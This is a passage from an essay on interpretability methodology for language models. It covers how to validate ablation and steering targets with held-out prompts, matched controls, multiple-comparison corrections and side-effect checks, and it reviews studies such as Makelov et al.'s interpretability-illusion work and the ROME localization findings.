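1. Choose the targets, the type of edit, its strength and the measure of success on one set of prompts, and then freeze them.
2. Apply the frozen edit to new prompts, including reworded ones.
3. Apply the same edit to control features that match the targets in frequency and strength of activity, or, for steering, to control directions that distort the residual stream equally.
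4. Report results at several strengths and in both directions.
5. Ablate the targets one at a time and together.
6. Measure abilities that should not change, and read some generated text.
7. Spend the same number of tests on targets chosen without the graph.

In Raj's study, behavioral gains on the selection questions correlated strongly with gains on new questions (rank correlation 0.945). Side effects carried over less well. Only 37.5% of the frozen edits still had a reliable effect and stayed within the 1-point limit on new benchmark questions, compared with 72.7% for the 3-point limit and 76.8% for the 5-point limit.

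Some of the failures at the 1-point limit are probably due to noise. An edit passes only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is above the limit, and one of the benchmarks had 1,172 new questions. An edit that changed 5% of those answers, with as many gains as losses, would fail more often than not. Showing reliably that an edit loses less than one point therefore requires much larger tests.

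Edits that passed could still damage abilities outside the three benchmarks, and the change in behavior did not always carry over from multiple-choice questions to free text. An intervention validates a target only for the abilities and formats the engineer has tested.

### Winners look better than they are

Testing on new prompts matters even when the first test was a real intervention. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of harmless requests, and an engineer tests 100 ablation targets, each on its own random sample of 100 requests from that set. If none of the targets has any effect, the measured refusal rates will still vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the best target will appear to reduce refusals by 12.5 points on average.

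Selection also exaggerates real effects. If the true effects and the measurement errors are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, the winner's true effect is on average half of its measured effect. Measuring the winner again on new prompts removes the bias, unless the engineer responds to a disappointing result by picking another winner from the same data. A high rank correlation like Raj's doesn't rule out shrinkage, since all the gains could halve without changing their order. CorrSteer's pruning is especially prone to this bias because it kept any feature that improved validation accuracy at all.

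Statistical tests need a correction for the number of targets tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis did not correct for the number of spots tested. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some of its activations still had nominally significant correlations with the sentiment of film reviews.

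If an engineer compares a target with 19 matched controls, a useless target has a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all. Among 100 useless targets, about five will do so. Keeping the chance that any of the 100 does so below 5% would take 1,999 controls per target, so retesting the few targets that beat their controls is usually more practical.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which would be a good check on a dependence graph. Because text has structure, a random network's activations will also depend on each other. Any edges that appear in both the random and trained networks' graphs may reflect the text more than anything the model learned.

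### Controls that rule something out

A random direction is a natural control for steering, but it can also change behavior. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used one random direction as its control in an experiment with generated stories. At strength 16, that direction alone lowered the rate of the target category, "social", by 6.6 percentage points. Steering toward the category raised the rate by 23.7 points compared with the random direction, but by only about 17 compared with no steering. The effect is clear either way, but its size depends on the baseline. Using many random directions and also reporting the unsteered result makes the estimate less dependent on any one direction.

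Random controls can also be too easy to beat. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons did almost nothing. On ten new questions, the reduction was 24%.

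Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values on other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The neurons have nearly the same activity on every question. The model needs them for the task, but there is no evidence they represent any particular capital. Ablating them to make the model forget Paris would probably harm its answers about other capitals just as much. A dependence graph could easily miss these neurons, because regression has difficulty detecting dependencies between variables that barely vary in the recordings.

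A stricter control is a set of targets that the same method selects for a different behavior. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit, because the circuits shared most of their components. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent within a task.

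For SAE features, a further control is an SAE with random decoder directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. On a benchmark that measures how well an edit changes one attribute while preserving others, these SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.62, about as well as fully trained ones. A successful edit with an SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses that feature's direction.

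If the engineer optimizes the edit at a proposed target, the edits at control locations need the same optimization. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) searched for the edit that would make a model most truthful at each of 24 randomly chosen attention heads. Edits at five of these heads worked as well as the edit at the location suggested by earlier analysis, yet a classifier could not read truthfulness well from any of the five. Without the random heads, the success of the edit at the suggested location would have looked like evidence that the model represented truthfulness there.

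### How much a screen helps

Suppose that 40 of an SAE's 16,384 features would change a behavior if ablated. An engineer who tests 100 random features will find 0.24 of them on average, and 78% of the time will find none. If a graph produces a shortlist of 100 features with 10% precision, testing them all will find ten. Finding ten by testing features at random would take about 4,000 tests.

The shortlist also makes a positive result more credible. Say that the test detects 80% of the effective features and wrongly passes 5% of the others:

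| Features tested | Effective features that pass | Other features that pass | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.2 | 5.0 | 4% |
| 100 from the graph | 8.0 | 4.5 | 64% |
| The graph's passes, tested again | 6.4 | 0.2 | 97% |

The last row assumes that the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Using new prompts helps with sampling noise, but an unsuitable control would mislead the engineer in both tests.

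Random choice from the whole SAE is a weak baseline, though, because ablating an inactive feature has no effect. If only 400 features are ever active on the relevant prompts, and they include all 40 effective ones, picking at random from those 400 also has a precision of 10%. In that case, the graph adds nothing beyond a list of active features. The graph's targets should be compared with equally long lists from the best simple methods, such as ranking features by activity on the relevant prompts, plain correlation or gradients.

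Comparing the precision of two methods takes more tests than most studies run. If the true precisions are 10% and 5%, a study needs about 430 tests per list to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 tests per list, a result of ten hits against five could easily be due to chance.

The shortlist in the example also misses 30 of the 40 effective features, which matters a great deal when the goal is to remove a behavior completely but not when it is to find one good steering target.

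### Predicting side effects before steering

A screen can also look for features with few side effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 SAE features in each of four models and measured two properties. Stability is how similar a feature's effect on the output scores is across texts, where 1 means the effects always lie along the same line. Collateral is the number of later SAE features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

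Duan then tried to predict both from statistics that require no steering, including how crowded a feature's decoder direction is, how often the feature is active together with other features, and how broadly its direction would affect the output scores. Without measures of activity strength, the predictions had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with a signed version of stability and 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of later features that moved.

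Duan ran the practical test on new texts and on features not used to fit the predictor, comparing features the predictor ranked as clean with ones it ranked as messy.

| Model | Stability: clean, messy | Collateral: clean, messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61, 0.54 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17, 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43, 0.45 |
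| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22, 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21, 0.28 |

Screening improved at least one measure in every model, but it improved both only in GPT-2 small, where the collateral result was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. The 26% reduction in Llama is large enough to be useful. But even the features ranked as clean had a stability of only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama, so their effects varied greatly between texts.

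The best single predictor of collateral also differed between models. It was crowding in GPT-2 small and the direct effect on output scores in Pythia and Llama. An engineer would therefore have to steer a few hundred features in each new model to fit a predictor before using it on the remaining features.

Predictions for small edits may not hold for strong ones. Duan's main experiments used a strength of 1, whereas Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used strengths from 5 to about 18 in one of their steering grids. When Duan varied the strength in GPT-2 small, the advantage in collateral was already weaker at a strength of 2. The number of later features an edit moves also does not directly measure how much worse the model's answers become, so this screen could help choose targets but could not replace a test of side effects.

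### Edits that work through an unused route

The pathways that Liu and Chen planted let edits succeed by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden values:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ contributes to the output. The first value, h₁, varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second, h₂, could affect the output but is always zero.

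We now run the network with x = 1 and patch in activations from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would have given the same output. The direction gets its correlation with the input from h₁ and its effect on the output from h₂, though neither contributes to the output in normal operation.

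Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task from the research on backup heads. They searched for a direction that represents which name comes first and patched it to make the model prefer the wrong name. In the table, a reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
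|---|---|---|
| A direction in the layer-8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that three key heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that token | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its inactive part, and patching the whole MLP had a slight opposite effect. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues even found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They call such MLP results an interpretability illusion.

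Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects good directions. In the toy network, part of the h₃ direction lies where changes in h₂ and h₃ cancel. With that part removed, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. By this standard h₃ would be an illusion, even though the network uses it to compute its output.

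They also think the MLP result shows very little, because only 4.2% of answers changed. The percentage reduction can be misleading when the model has almost no preference between the names. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for it shrinks by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. They think such directions reflect how networks represent information, and that "illusion" is the wrong word for them.

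The objection about h₃ is correct, so losing the effect when part of a direction is removed does not prove that a target is bad. The comparison with the whole MLP is stronger evidence against a target. If one direction has a large effect and the complete activation has none, the effect depends on a combination of values that the model does not normally produce. An engineer may still use that direction on the kinds of input tested, but the recordings contain no examples of the combination, so no graph estimated from them can predict when the edit will stop working.

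Steering and ablation of SAE features often act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer such cases. Everything earlier layers contribute at a token passes through the stream, so no parallel route bypasses the edit at that position.

### Where information is and where to edit

An intervention can correctly show where a model carries information and still be a poor guide to another kind of intervention. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 652 facts that the language model GPT-J predicts correctly. The study located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as the name of a university, and then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time. If restoring those activations brings back the right answer, the layers carry information about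 the fact.

They then used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer, to replace the fact with a false one. If a fact were easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should have worked best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects. At layer 6, the one ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

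Hase and colleagues found that ROME's success rate was at least 96% in every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But across four editing methods and five editing goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, tracing still never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the editing task also used a noisy subject, which made the task as similar as possible to tracing.

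Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that an edit like ROME's is approximately equivalent to intervening along one direction in the MLP, and that this direction includes a component that cannot affect the output by itself. Such an edit could create a new route to the false answer in a layer that never stored the original fact.

Causal tracing is an intervention, so it should be better evidence than an edge in a dependence graph, yet it failed to predict the result of a different intervention. An engineer should therefore test a target with the intervention they plan to use, since success with steering doesn't validate the target for ablation, or vice versa.

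### Several sets of targets that all work

A successful test also doesn't show that the graph found the only mechanism, or the main one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations in terms of logic gates.

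Larger networks had more explanations, although training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these toy networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

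Yavuz found a milder version of it in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two-step questions. One example asks for the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the first step gives Simba and the second gives the right answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the first step alone. This made the model rank the first-step answer above the right one for 28 of 32 questions, while replacing twelve random neurons never did.

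Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. The smallest subset that changed the preference contained between one and eight neurons, depending on the question. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the preference. The neurons' joint effect was typically around 80% of the sum of their separate effects, so testing them one at a time and adding the results would have overestimated the group's effect.

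The same groups had much weaker effects on other questions. Part of their effect was general disruption, because values taken from an unrelated two-step question reduced the right answer's margin almost enough to reverse it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect alternative circuits. As a network grows, the number of possible circuits grows so fast that some with little overlap must produce nearly the same output.

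When several sets of features can each produce a behavior, an engineer can steer with any of them. Having several sets also makes the behavior harder to remove, because ablating one may leave another in place. If a graph and a gradient method choose different sets and both work, neither method is wrong, and the engineer should compare the sets' side effects and how well they transfer to new prompts.

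### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers often treat a successful intervention as proof of a causal explanation without stating the assumptions this requires. None of the 30 papers they examined had a section dedicated to identification assumptions. By their count, 19 to 26 of the papers used a measure such as an ablation effect or circuit faithfulness in place of those assumptions.

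The zero is weaker evidence than it seems. The two coders worked only from titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year. Abstracts rarely mention what sections a paper has, so the coders would probably have found none even if several existed. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

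A smaller audit of ten papers did search the main texts. It also found no dedicated section, though six papers partly discussed their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them all. Even in a random sample of ten, finding no such section would be compatible with up to a quarter of all papers having one. Lin and Liu say that the sample can't show how common the problem is.

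Their proposal, which doesn't depend on the count, is that papers should say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. The paper on CAS-BiPO shows why this is useful. It listed its three conditions, so readers can check them and find that positivity fails.
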